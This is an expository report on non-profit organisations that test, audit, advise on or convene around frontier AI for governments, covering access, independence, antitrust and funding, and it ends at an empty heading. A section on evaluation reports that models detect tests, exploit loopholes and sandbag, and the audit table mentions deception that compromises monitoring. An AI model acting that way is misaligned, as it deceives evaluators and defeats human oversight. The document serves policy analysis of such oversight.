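# Public-interest organisations that mediate between frontier AI and governments

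## What these organisations do and why governments use them

A small group of non-profit research organisations carries access, evidence or advice between the companies that build advanced AI and the governments that must decide what to do about it. These intermediaries belong to neither side. Some test models, some inspect how companies manage risk, and some mainly advise. METR, an American group, tests models and investigates incidents. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) does research and advises. GovAI says that it began at Oxford in 2018 and became an independent non-profit in 2021, and that its alumni have moved into government and into DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Such moves give intermediaries much of their expertise, but they also give outsiders a continuing reason to question the intermediaries' independence.

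### Frontier AI and who builds it

General-purpose AI covers models and systems that can do many kinds of task, from drafting text to writing software. Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a general-purpose system as frontier if its performance across a broad set of tests is no more than one year behind the best. As the best systems improve, a model can therefore drop out of the category without changing. The definition is based on capability rather than spending or computing power because capability bears more directly on risk. It also separates developers, which train such models or substantially extend them, from the many firms that only build products on someone else's model.

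Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the most prominent developers, and few others can afford to join them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars and reports that costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. At that price, an outside laboratory cannot check a developer's work by repeating it. The industry is also concentrated in two countries. Of the notable models the research group Epoch counted for 2024, 64.5% came from the United States and 24.2% from China, so most governments are dealing with companies outside their jurisdiction.

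### What companies know and officials do not

Developers know what data they used, what safety problems came up during training and how the model did on internal tests. They keep much of this private. Bengio and colleagues accept that there are legitimate reasons for secrecy, such as intellectual property and security, but add that it can also hide questionable practices, including training on unlicensed material. The data matter for safety too. Researchers have shown that filtering a model's training data can keep it from acquiring knowledge about biological threats. An official who does not know what went into a model cannot tell whether its developer filtered the data.

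Companies also use some models internally before releasing them, or without ever releasing them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that a model automating a company's own research may be more capable than anything the public can use. An official who tries the public product may therefore be seeing a weaker system than the one the company uses internally.

Fuller disclosure would only partly help. Brundage and colleagues argue that many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential. Even the details a company could publish need experts to interpret them, and government agencies often struggle to hire these experts. The best systems also improve from month to month, while a major law usually takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect.

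*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) offers a precedent from the energy industry, where companies did not fully share their insights into climate impacts with policymakers or the public. The comparison fits internal test results that an AI developer keeps to itself, but it fits less well when the developer does not know the answer either. Researchers cannot yet reliably explain why a model produces a particular output, so a government would still lack that explanation even if it obtained all of a developer's files. Intermediaries therefore run tests to generate new evidence, as well as passing on existing evidence.

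Officials face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". They may entrench rules that do not work if they act early, but harm may occur while they wait for conclusive data. Credible outside testing eases this dilemma by providing some of the evidence sooner, ideally before a model is released.

### Three parties and one uncertain client

The arrangement involves a company, a government and an intermediary. The company has the models, the records and the staff who understand them. The government has the authority to legislate, investigate and refuse to buy. The intermediary brings technical staff and whatever access it has negotiated. The company gets an outside check that customers and officials may believe when they would not believe the company, and sometimes an early warning of a flaw. Officials get a reading of the evidence that they could not produce themselves in the time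 available. The intermediary gets access to systems that outsiders otherwise cannot see, and a hearing for its findings.

Some governments also test models themselves. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart have examined models before release, and Brundage and colleagues report that this work found safety issues that developers then fixed. This is good evidence that outside testing is useful, but it comes from state bodies rather than independent ones. The case for independent organisations rests on other grounds. They can often hire and adapt faster than a ministry, and those that work with several companies can spot patterns and pass good practice from one to another. They are also further from politics. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes two shifts in the British institute's mandate within 15 months, from AI safety in general towards national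 security. In Washington, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), staff at the government's AI centre have been reporting informally to a White House office, although the centre is an independent division of the Commerce Department.

However, because a non-profit is independent of the state, it has no power to compel companies to cooperate. Except in the few places where the law requires some form of disclosure or assessment, its access depends on the company's permission, which the company can withdraw.

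It is hard to say who the intermediary's client is. *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to protect humans from AI* (Johnson, 2026) describes evaluators as professionals who audit systems "on behalf of the companies that create them", even as policymakers turn to them for protection from those companies' products. Brundage and colleagues found that developers usually grant non-public access through one-off agreements, whose terms the public rarely sees, and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment.

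In most professional work, the client hires and pays the expert and uses the result. With these organisations, a foundation may pay, a company provides access, officials use the result, and the public bears the risk if the result is wrong. METR, for instance, has said that it takes no funding from frontier AI companies, but it still needs their consent to see unreleased models. The client is best understood as whoever must rely on the finding, meaning officials and the public. The company is then the subject of the work. It keeps some rights, such as the protection of real trade secrets and a chance to correct factual errors, but it has no say in the conclusion.

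The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, comes close to this position. Its signatories want evaluators to keep full editorial control. They would bar frontier AI companies from owning or governing an evaluation organisation or having other significant business with it, and would rule out any payment that depends on the findings. These conditions would still allow a company to pay a flat fee, and an evaluator that depends on such fees has an interest in winning the next contract.

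An organisation whose client is the public still has to decide which members of the public to serve and which of their worries to address. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), a paper on how to set up outside bodies that check AI systems, criticises current work for leaning towards frontier companies and catastrophic risks. It proposes extending the same scrutiny to the everyday AI tools that ordinary businesses buy and use. An evaluator with a dozen staff cannot do both well, so it has to choose whose questions to answer.

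### The company and the model

An intermediary has to examine what a model can do and what it tends to do. It also has to examine the company, using different methods, to learn whether the company monitors its systems, how it reacts to warning signs, and who can delay a release and on what grounds. Testing the model alone can mislead. Brundage and colleagues warn against judging a whole organisation from one component, since harm can also arise from weak security, poor decisions or a model that is never released. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation that studies whether models deceive their developers, argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught an incident earlier that year involving OpenAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

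Both subjects can affect the evidence about themselves. A company can do so in ordinary ways, by offering access late, defining the scope narrowly, answering only the questions it likes or holding back an unwelcome passage. None of this requires bad faith, because commercial pressure and caution about secrets will cause much of it. The remedies, familiar from financial auditing, are access to original records, interviews with staff, published terms and, in the end, legal duties.

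Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use, an ability known as evaluation awareness, and exploit loopholes in the tests. In experiments, some models have also scored lower under evaluation than they could have, which researchers call sandbagging. A reassuring result may therefore reflect the test conditions more than the model's behaviour in real use. Legal duties to evaluate models do not solve this problem. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* describes mandatory evaluation as "necessary but not sufficient" if a system can hide capabilities from its examiners.

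The two difficulties also make each other worse. The best ways to detect evaluation awareness involve examining a model's internal workings, training history and behaviour in real use, all of which the company controls. An evaluator who suspects evaluation awareness must therefore ask the company for the means to check, and has no other source even if they also distrust the company.

### Boundary organisations

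Sociologists of science call bodies that work between experts and officials "boundary organisations". Guston (2001), in *Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science*, started from research on "boundary work", the activity by which people distinguish science from everything else. On this view, the distinction has no fixed basis, and scientists and others draw and redraw it to suit their circumstances and strategy. Some blurring helps, since advice improves when scientists and regulators work closely. With too much, politics may take over the science, or people may pass off political choices as technical ones. Guston proposed that boundary organisations could keep this boundary stable.

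*Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science* (Guston, Clark and colleagues, 2000) sets three criteria for a boundary organisation. It helps to create things that both sides can use for their own ends, as when a scientist uses a patent to establish priority and a politician uses the same patent to measure what research funding has produced. It involves people from both sides, along with professionals who mediate, and it answers separately to each side. In the United States, for example, a land-grant college employs county agricultural educators, while an elected local committee helps set their programme and can recommend that the college dismiss them.

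The organisation in that literature most like today's AI intermediaries is the Health Effects Institute. In 1977 Congress required carmakers to prove that their products did not threaten public health, but the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had little trust in the industry's research. The institute's founders persuaded both sides to pay about $3 million each for a third party. The sponsors approved appointments to the board, whose first chair was the former Watergate prosecutor Archibald Cox, but the board then acted independently. One committee chose and oversaw the research. Another reviewed the results, and the institute published its critique with the investigators' report. The National Academy of Sciences examined the institute in 1993 and found that its research was of high quality but not relevant or timely enough. Slow research would be a more serious problem in AI, where a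 model may be out of date within the year.

Much of this carries over. A good evaluation report can help a company decide on a release and an official decide on a rule, and the people who write it often know both industry and government. But the comparison is imperfect, and the differences affect how far anyone should trust the arrangement.

The most important difference is accountability. The EPA paid half of the institute's budget and had a say in its board. A typical AI intermediary has no such tie to any government, so one of Guston's two lines of accountability is often informal or missing. Guston also wrote about science and politics, whereas the expert side in frontier AI consists largely of companies whose products and conduct are under examination. Guston and colleagues measured an organisation's success by whether it satisfies both sets of principals. That measure is ambiguous for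 a watchdog, because a company that is always satisfied with its examiner may be getting lenient treatment. Cash, Clark and colleagues noted in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (2002) that the line between science and policy is only one of several that hinder the use of knowledge in decisions. For frontier AI, the line between confidential and public information is at least as much of an obstacle.

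An unreleased model can also behave differently when it is being tested, whereas carbon monoxide has the same effect on the body whether or not anyone is measuring it. And an outside laboratory needs the developer to give it access to the model, while it can obtain carbon monoxide without asking a carmaker.

### From personal contacts to formal testing

Governments have protocols for talking to one another, but until 2023 they had none for talking to OpenAI and Anthropic, Matt Clifford told TIME. Clifford, an entrepreneur who chaired the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency and was on first-name terms with the heads of the leading AI companies, filled part of this gap himself. That spring he helped design the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government body modelled on the UK's Vaccine Taskforce, and in June several developers agreed to give it priority access to their models for safety testing.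 He then led negotiations at the AI Safety Summit in November, where 29 nations signed a declaration and nine companies agreed to let government institutes test models before release.

Personal brokerage was quick, and it probably suited a moment when nobody knew what a formal arrangement should look like. But trust in one well-connected person does not automatically pass to a successor, and outsiders cannot inspect it. The taskforce became the UK AI Safety Institute that November, and the United States, Singapore and Japan set up their own institutes. In August 2024 the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that covered access to major new models before and after release. Testing now had staff, methods and written terms, though participation was still voluntary for companies.

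In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and narrowed its focus. That year, by Bengio and colleagues' count, 12 companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of more capable models, and a few jurisdictions began to make such practices legal requirements. Outsiders therefore had more company promises to check, while evaluation awareness was making the checks less reliable. A proposed British bill would have made evaluation mandatory, but Parliament had not passed such a bill by early 2026.

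Demand for outside evaluators rose sharply in September 2026, when the heads of several frontier AI companies called for embedding them inside the companies with access close to an employee's. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi 2026) described established groups, consultancies and start-ups competing to become the industry's accepted examiners. At the time, the White House wanted companies to police themselves, and few people expected quick legislation. Some officials and AI executives thought the established groups were too close to the leading companies. Henry Papadatos, who directs the non-profit SaferAI, welcomed the companies' new openness but told Curi that it was "only based on their goodwill". In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors and presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under a White House accord (Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat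 Embeds Good Evaluators*). *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (NPR 2026) reported that the access looked much more restrictive than the "employee level" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

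## Choosing a role

An organisation that wants to mediate between AI developers and governments has to decide what it will deliver. An evaluator delivers test results, an auditor gives an opinion on whether a company meets a standard, a clearinghouse summarises what several companies know, and a convenor brings people together to talk. Many organisations combine these roles, but the roles require different things from companies and tend to fail in different ways.

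### Evaluators

METR and Apollo Research test models and comment on developers' safety claims. SecureBio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics, tests whether models could help someone misuse biology. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, builds tools for examining how models behave.

An evaluation usually starts from a particular harm. The evaluator and developer agree on which version of the model to test, for how long and with which safeguards switched off. The evaluator then builds tasks that stand in for the harm, tries to draw out the model's best performance, scores the results and judges what they imply about real danger. The developer normally sees a draft of the report and can correct factual errors.

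Evaluators differ in how much of this they do from scratch. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an association of large developers, describes three functions. The first is confirmation, in which the evaluator checks the developer's own work. It may rerun a test, especially if the model fell just short of a danger threshold, or ask whether a biology test measures the ability to make a weapon or only general knowledge of microbiology. It may also trace the developer's reasoning from test results to the conclusion that a model is safe. The second is robustness work, in which the evaluator uses its own methods and attacks the safeguards as a criminal might. The third is supplementation, in which the evaluator provides the developer with specialist knowledge or extra staff.

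Some of these functions are much more useful to an official than others. Rerunning a test can show that a number is right even when the test was poor, and an evaluator who only supplements the developer's team is close to being a contractor. When a company reports that outsiders tested its model, an official should find out which of these functions they performed.

Evaluators also review risk reports, in which a company argues that its models are safe enough. For example, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Such reviews give officials a second opinion on the whole argument, which a test score cannot provide, but the reviewer needs access to the unpublished evidence behind the report.

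Officials receive a finding about one model, on one date, under stated conditions. To produce it, the evaluator needs time, early access to the model, and ideally a version without safeguards. Brundage and colleagues found that at the end of 2025 most evaluators still had no more access than an ordinary user, and that companies often updated their systems without inviting evaluators back. The typical failure is therefore that people apply a correct result too widely. Officials keep relying on a test after the company has changed a filter or connected the model to new tools.

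### Auditors

An auditor starts from a standard or a company's claim and gathers evidence on whether the company meets the standard or the claim is true. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors have deep and secure access to non-public information, which they would use to verify specific claims, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model, and to evaluate the company's systems and practices against relevant standards.

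The auditor and the company first agree a contract that sets the audit's scope. The auditor then obtains access, gathers and analyses evidence, and hears the company's response. If the company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against the company, as financial auditors do. The auditor then reports what it examined, what it left out and why, how it reached its conclusions, and how confident it is in them. Monitoring continues after the report, and the conclusions lapse if something important changes.

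The proposal covers misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. Brundage and colleagues checked this list against the 300 most recent entries in a public database of AI incidents. It covered all of them except those that involved other kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars, or did little harm. The list leaves out slower changes, such as people losing skills by relying on AI, because these are hard to trace to one company's decisions.

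Brundage and colleagues give four reasons for auditing the whole company and not just one product. The auditor may examine the safest product while a riskier one runs elsewhere in the company. Settings may change after the test. Components that are safe separately may be unsafe together, as when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat becomes part of a system that chains many small tasks. A company may protect its public service well but leave the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, open to theft, and a thief can run the model without the public safeguards.

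Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how far they can rely on an audit. Each level adds to the access and evidence of the level before it.

| Level | Time and rough cost | Access | What the auditor can catch | What the auditor can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of a model through an interface, with filters on or off; some internal information | Dangerous abilities that appear in standard tests; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; practice that differs from the documents; any deliberate concealment |
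| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial access to internals; safety records; samples of logs; interviews across several teams | Sloppy practice; cherry-picked test results; basic security failures | Problems in areas not sampled; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to internals; authority to examine any system or decision; continuous monitoring | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; tampered hardware |
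| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has foreseen |

The cost figures are loose estimates. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They count METR's review of the sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits, but acknowledge that some other industries would not call work at that level an audit. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of the year, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 possibly in 2027, if enough investment came soon.

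For officials, the largest step is from AAL-2 to AAL-3. At AAL-1 the auditor takes most of what the company says at face value, and at AAL-2 the auditor still assumes that the company is not actively deceiving it. Audits at both levels can expose carelessness, but an official who suspects deliberate deception would need at least AAL-3, which the proposal describes as very difficult today.

Auditors also lack detailed, widely accepted criteria for frontier AI, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge, so they may have to rely heavily on the company's own safety policy. A company with an undemanding policy could then pass easily. Financial auditing has a related problem, because the public often believes an audit guarantees the absence of fraud when auditors promise much less. Stating an audit's assurance level would help, provided that officials and journalists repeat it along with the verdict.

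Several contributors to the proposal work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could carry out such audits, so they have a professional interest in the idea. The proposal's lead author, Miles Brundage, formerly worked on policy at OpenAI and founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) reported the institute's launch. AVERI promotes auditing more than it conducts audits. Brundage wrote in *The Launch of AVERI* that the institute was not exactly trying to be the auditor, though it planned some pilots.

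One pilot followed in August 2026. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside a secure enclave, a protected computing environment that kept Google's weights and AVERI's questions confidential. Both sides could approve the code before the encrypted material entered the enclave. This arrangement removes one common reason for refusing outsiders access, but Flash-Lite is a small model from 2025, and the test examined its answers to safety prompts, which is much narrower than examining a company.

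### Clearinghouses and the Frontier Security Institute

Evaluators and auditors usually report on one company at a time. A clearinghouse would collect findings from several companies, make them comparable, remove identifying details, and give officials a combined account that shows whether a danger is common across the industry. This works only if rival companies hand over candid findings, including embarrassing ones. The clearinghouse can also fail if it removes details that officials need or leaves enough for a reader to guess the source.

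The Frontier Security Institute's *Frontier AI Meets National Security*, an undated preview page for the organisation's website, describes the institute as a clearinghouse between frontier AI companies and the US federal government. The page gives three reasons for needing one and presents each as sufficient by itself:

- Antitrust: companies cannot share findings with one another directly without legal exposure under competition law.
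- Attribution: companies cannot speak publicly about competitors' capabilities, or about national security threats that their own systems bring to light.
- Capacity: government lacks the technical depth, contracting speed and forecasting ability to keep up.

The preview lists four lines of work. "Lab Distillation" is the clearinghouse itself, which combines companies' findings and removes attribution. The second, with the company Scale AI, is a framework for testing models against specific national security uses. The institute also plans research on how AI affects deterrence between nuclear powers, and a week-long course for federal policymakers with George Mason University.

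The institute exists and has staff, but it shows little sign of running a clearinghouse. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026) announced it on June 2, 2026 as a "translation layer" between AI developers and the national security establishment, and did not mention pooling companies' findings. A later release from the Frontier Security Institute named 14 fellows, including former CIA analysts and a wargame designer, and described assessments, wargames, briefings and closed-door meetings. Neither announcement names a developer that has supplied findings. The preview's research page, Frontier Security Institute's *Four programs. One shared workflow*, listed the first publications in all four lines as still in preparation. On this evidence, the institute now works mainly as an adviser and convenor, and the clearinghouse is at most a plan.

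Its independence is also complicated. The Frontier Security Institute's *Leadership built for this mission* describes it as an independently governed affiliate of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI and funds the institute. The institute says it has its own leadership and editorial standards. The Center's president came from the developer xAI and earlier worked at Scale AI, the institute's testing partner. The institute's fellows may hold their main jobs at AI companies or defence contractors, and may help federal partners with acquisition. None of this shows bias, but before handing over any findings, a rival of xAI might reasonably ask who can see them, and the institute would need published rules to answer.

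In its *Frequently asked questions*, the Frontier Security Institute promises officials analysis free of advocacy and companies "validation that the labs can stand behind". These promises conflict when a test goes badly. An organisation that tests a model must be willing to publish a result its developer rejects, but a clearinghouse depends on that developer to keep sending information.

### How far the antitrust argument holds

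Antitrust law discourages AI companies from cooperating. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* gives the example of distillation, which is training a new model on another model's outputs to copy its abilities. Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, testified that its members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation by foreign companies, and had not discussed how to counter it. Company lawyers struggle to approve quick contact between researchers because the legal analysis depends on the facts of each case and formal agency opinions often take months.

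The rules became less clear in late 2024, when the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration among competitors. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, noted that the agencies offered no replacement. The institute responded to their later inquiry by asking for guidance on AI safety and security. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) argues that policymakers already have the tools to ease companies' fears.

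Just Security concludes that some sharing of security information is presumably lawful already and that uncertainty deters companies. Members of the Frontier Model Forum do share some, so the evidence doesn't support the claim that companies "cannot legally" share findings. Cybersecurity offers a precedent. In 2014 the two agencies declared that antitrust law should not obstruct legitimate sharing of cyber threat information, and a 2015 statute gave companies explicit protection. The statute may have changed little about what was legal, but it made companies far more certain of the law.

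The argument also fits the proposed clearinghouse poorly. The antitrust risk here comes mainly from dealings between competitors. A company that tells the government about a danger in its own model is not making an agreement with a rival, so it doesn't need a clearinghouse for antitrust protection. When findings do go back to other companies, using a middleman doesn't automatically protect them, because American courts can find an agreement between competitors who coordinate through a third party. A clearinghouse can lower the risk by passing on technical findings and withholding prices, release dates and product plans, but an industry body with the same rules and legal advice could provide the same protection.

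Joint delay is harder because, if several companies agreed to hold back their models while they fixed a shared weakness, a court might see an agreement to restrict output, which can be unlawful whatever its benefits. A bill that two senators and two representatives introduced on July 23, 2026 would protect good-faith cooperation on six kinds of serious AI security risk, including coordinated delays if the companies notify the Justice Department first. The companies would have to prove that they acted only to address those risks. The Just Security article was written by people who advised on the bill and support it, which may have influenced its account of how much companies need it. If the bill passed, the antitrust reason for a separate clearinghouse would largely disappear.

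The institute's other two reasons are partly right. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have each publicly disclosed distillation campaigns, so companies can speak about threats to their own systems when it suits them. Warning about a rival is harder because it looks self-serving, and anonymity could help with that. Governments do have limited technical capacity, but that is a reason to want technical help of any kind. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) calls for an AI threat fusion center. In the US, fusion centers are offices where public agencies pool intelligence, and a government that ran one for AI could take companies' warnings directly.

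### Convenors and expert dialogues

A convenor picks a question, decides whom to invite, sets rules on confidentiality, circulates material to discuss, runs the meeting and writes up what participants will allow. The role requires little from companies except the time of well-informed staff, so it is the easiest one to start with. Officials get explanations, contacts and early notice of disagreements, but not verified evidence, because participants don't have to prove what they say.

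The material a convenor presents affects how useful a meeting is. *IST Convenes Industry, Government, and Researchers on AI and National Security* (Verman and Karlen, 2026) describes a meeting at which the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, presented a survey of national security practitioners. A survey gives participants specific findings to dispute. The Center for Frontier AI Security (2025), by contrast, announced its launch by listing Nvidia, Google, OpenAI and Amazon's cloud business among the guests. A guest list shows that a convenor can attract people, but it is little evidence of whether the conversation changed any decision. Convening usually fails by becoming a series of regular meetings among people who already agree, with no critics or smaller companies present.

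Some convenors work across borders through what diplomats call "track two" dialogues, which are unofficial talks between experts rather than governments. The best-known model is the Pugwash conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War from 1957. The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought Chinese and Western scientists together since October 2023. At their second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, participants including Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao proposed red lines, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

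Experts can explore ideas in such meetings that their governments are not ready to endorse, and a government can disown an idea that goes badly. But participants cannot commit anyone, so a dialogue needs a way to pass ideas to officials on each side, usually through participants who advise them. Some participants may also be less free than others to depart from their government's position, and outsiders can rarely judge how free they are. Nor can a dialogue show whether anyone respects a red line. Brundage and colleagues suggest that checking an agreement between the United States and China might require AAL-4, so the talks can produce proposals well before anyone is able to verify compliance with them.

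### Industry bodies, firms and government institutes

One competitor for the non-profit roles is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It helps members share information and publishes reports on safety practice. It can reach people inside these companies whom an outsider might never meet, and its members have a direct interest in learning about a flaw they share. But neither SpaceXAI nor any start-up is a member.

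The Forum also answers to the companies. Its report on outside assessment says that assessments can complement internal safety processes but do not replace them, and it leaves developers to choose when to engage assessors and how deeply. The report is useful to officials as a fair description of current practice, but they would have to ask elsewhere to find out whether a member had ignored a warning.

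Commercial firms can supply more staff and secure facilities than a small non-profit can. They include consultancies such as Accenture, which has a contract with Anthropic. A firm's report normally goes to the client, so officials see it only if the client agrees or a law requires it. Brundage and colleagues would allow both for-profit and non-profit auditors, and cite Underwriters Laboratories, which has long tested consumer products for the companies that make them. They also cite Enron, whose collapse showed the danger of an auditor depending too heavily on a few large clients. That danger is greater in frontier AI because there are so few clients.

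A government institute reports directly to officials and may be able to use classified information. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit the UK AI Security Institute with attracting skilled staff on lower pay than companies offer, which is evidence that governments can build the necessary capacity. But like a non-profit, the institute cannot compel companies to share models.

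The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* includes a proposal for a halfway arrangement in the United States. Federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, would sit between developers and agencies, and cleared federal agencies would keep the final decision. The centres would not depend on developers' money because agreements with their government sponsors restrict their outside work. The proposal acknowledges that another assessor adds time and cost.

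### One finding by three routes

Suppose an unreleased model from Company A, with its safeguards off, can guide a biology student through a step that has previously stopped amateurs from making a dangerous pathogen. Two of four other leading developers have seen hints of the same ability in their own models.

An evaluator testing Company A's model would find the ability directly. It would repeat the test, ask a specialist whether the instructions would work, and check whether the safeguards block them when switched on. It would tell Company A first. If the contract allows disclosure, officials would then receive the model's name, a description of the test and an estimate of the danger, which is enough to ask the company for a delay. They would not learn about the other two developers. If the contract lets the company block disclosure, officials might learn nothing before release.

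A clearinghouse would wait for the companies to report, then work out whether three different tests had measured the same ability before telling officials that three of five leading developers had found it. That is better evidence that the problem is general, and it might persuade a health ministry to tighten controls on DNA purchases. But officials would not know which company to contact about next week's release. Hiding the source would also be difficult with only five contributors, since mentioning an imminent release might identify Company A. The clearinghouse would need a rule, agreed before any finding arrived, on when an urgent danger overrides anonymity.

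In an industry body, Company A's safety staff could tell their counterparts how to test for the ability and which safeguards worked, once lawyers had approved the conversation. Other members might fix the problem within days, which neither of the other routes ensures. But a developer outside the body would hear nothing, and members would hesitate to discuss jointly delaying their releases. Officials might see only a general paper on biological testing months later.

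An evaluator can offset some of the drawbacks of its role by asking Company A for two permissions before testing begins. One would allow it to tell a named government contact about a severe danger within a fixed number of days. The other would allow it to share the test, without the results, with other developers.

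## Funding and governing an independent organisation

An evaluator that asks a company for permission to warn officials must be able to keep operating if the company refuses. If the company provides the evaluator's income, computing power or employees' next jobs, it can influence the work without requesting any edits. Founders can limit that influence through their choice of funders and conflict-of-interest rules, which are easier to settle before the first contract.

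### Where the money comes from

Philanthropy pays for much of the non-profit work. A foundation that sells no AI has no direct reason to want a lenient report, but it has its own priorities, and grant-funded organisations tend to study what their donors worry about. Some donors may also own shares in AI companies. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's independence standard, allows donors' stakes to go undisclosed.

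Grants can also be too small or end too soon. A proposal in Tech Policy Press describes philanthropic support as unpredictable and insufficient. Elizabeth Barnes, who founded METR, has written that fundraising partly limits its hiring, especially since pay at AI companies has risen quickly. A foundation that wants an evaluator to resist pressure from a company should therefore commit funding for several years.

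Fees paid by the company being examined can grow with the amount of testing, which grants rarely do. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) defends such fees, arguing that evaluators deserve fair pay like their counterparts in established industries. Apollo charges market rates and refuses any payment that depends on the result, but it still has to win future contracts from the companies it examines.

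Accountants deal with this partly by limiting their dependence on any one client. Under their international code of ethics, an audit firm's independence is considered threatened if a listed company supplies more than 15% of its fees two years running. An evaluator whose only clients were frontier AI companies would need at least seven, all paying the same amount, to stay below that limit. The Frontier Model Forum has six members, so in practice the evaluator would need substantial income from elsewhere.

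A pooled industry fund would weaken the link between one company's payment and one report. A proposal in Tech Policy Press would have the Frontier Model Forum start an AI Assessment Fund by convening its founding members and providing the first money. If companies could not withdraw from the fund after a bad report, no company could punish an evaluator by cancelling its fee. But the contributors would all still prefer cheap and mild testing, and the Forum answers to them. The Health Effects Institute avoided this problem because the government paid half its budget. An AI fund without public money would at least need trustees from outside the industry and contributions fixed years ahead.

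Government funding comes from the people who have to rely on the findings. In 2024 the NTIA, a US agency that advises on communications policy, favoured more federal support for independent auditing, including research grants, prizes, computing power and help with access to systems. It also wanted the government to build its own capacity as a backstop. Public funding carries political risk, since a new minister can change the organisation's focus or cut its budget. An evaluator may also hesitate to embarrass a ministry that funds it, for example by finding fault with a model the ministry has just bought.

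Insurers are attractive funders because, unlike the others, they lose money if an assessment is too generous. American fire insurers backed Underwriters Laboratories in the 1890s for this reason. But an insurer has little reason to pay for the study of disasters that its policies exclude or whose losses would exceed its policy limits, and it may keep its findings private so that it can price cover better than its rivals. Insurance money is therefore better suited to tests for common, measurable losses than to work on the catastrophic risks that most concern today's evaluators.

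### METR and its free tokens

METR relies mainly on donations. It lists supporters including the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and individuals at the trading firm Jane Street. The UK AI Security Institute has also contributed, and a small part of METR's income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office.

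METR says it refuses money from AI companies. It also turns down donations from their employees, and its *Why donate?* extends the ban to gifts made at an employee's direction. This is stricter than its earlier position. Barnes once described METR as open to such gifts if they made up less than half of its funding and did not come from senior decision-makers.

METR accepts what it calls "significant free tokens" from the companies it examines. Tokens are the small pieces of text by which companies measure and bill the use of their models. METR uses the free ones for evaluations, research and engineering. An evaluator has to run the model it is testing, so tokens for evaluations are better seen as part of the access than as a gift. But when METR uses free tokens to write its software or pursue its own research, it saves money that it would otherwise have to raise. Those tokens are a subsidy,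 which the companies can end.

Barnes acknowledged this, citing free model access as an example of METR's conflicting incentives. METR's claim to take no money is accurate, but officials should not read it as meaning that METR receives nothing of value. METR could deal with much of the problem by publishing the retail value of the tokens each company supplies and the share used for work other than evaluation. It could also pay for that share.

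Refusing payment does not guarantee an evaluator control over the text. METR (2026) examined Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, under an unpaid agreement. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final version for Anthropic's report on the model. METR disclosed all of this at the top of the page, but the arrangement still falls short of the full editorial control that the AI Evaluator Forum asks for in its open letter.

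### Anthropic and Accenture

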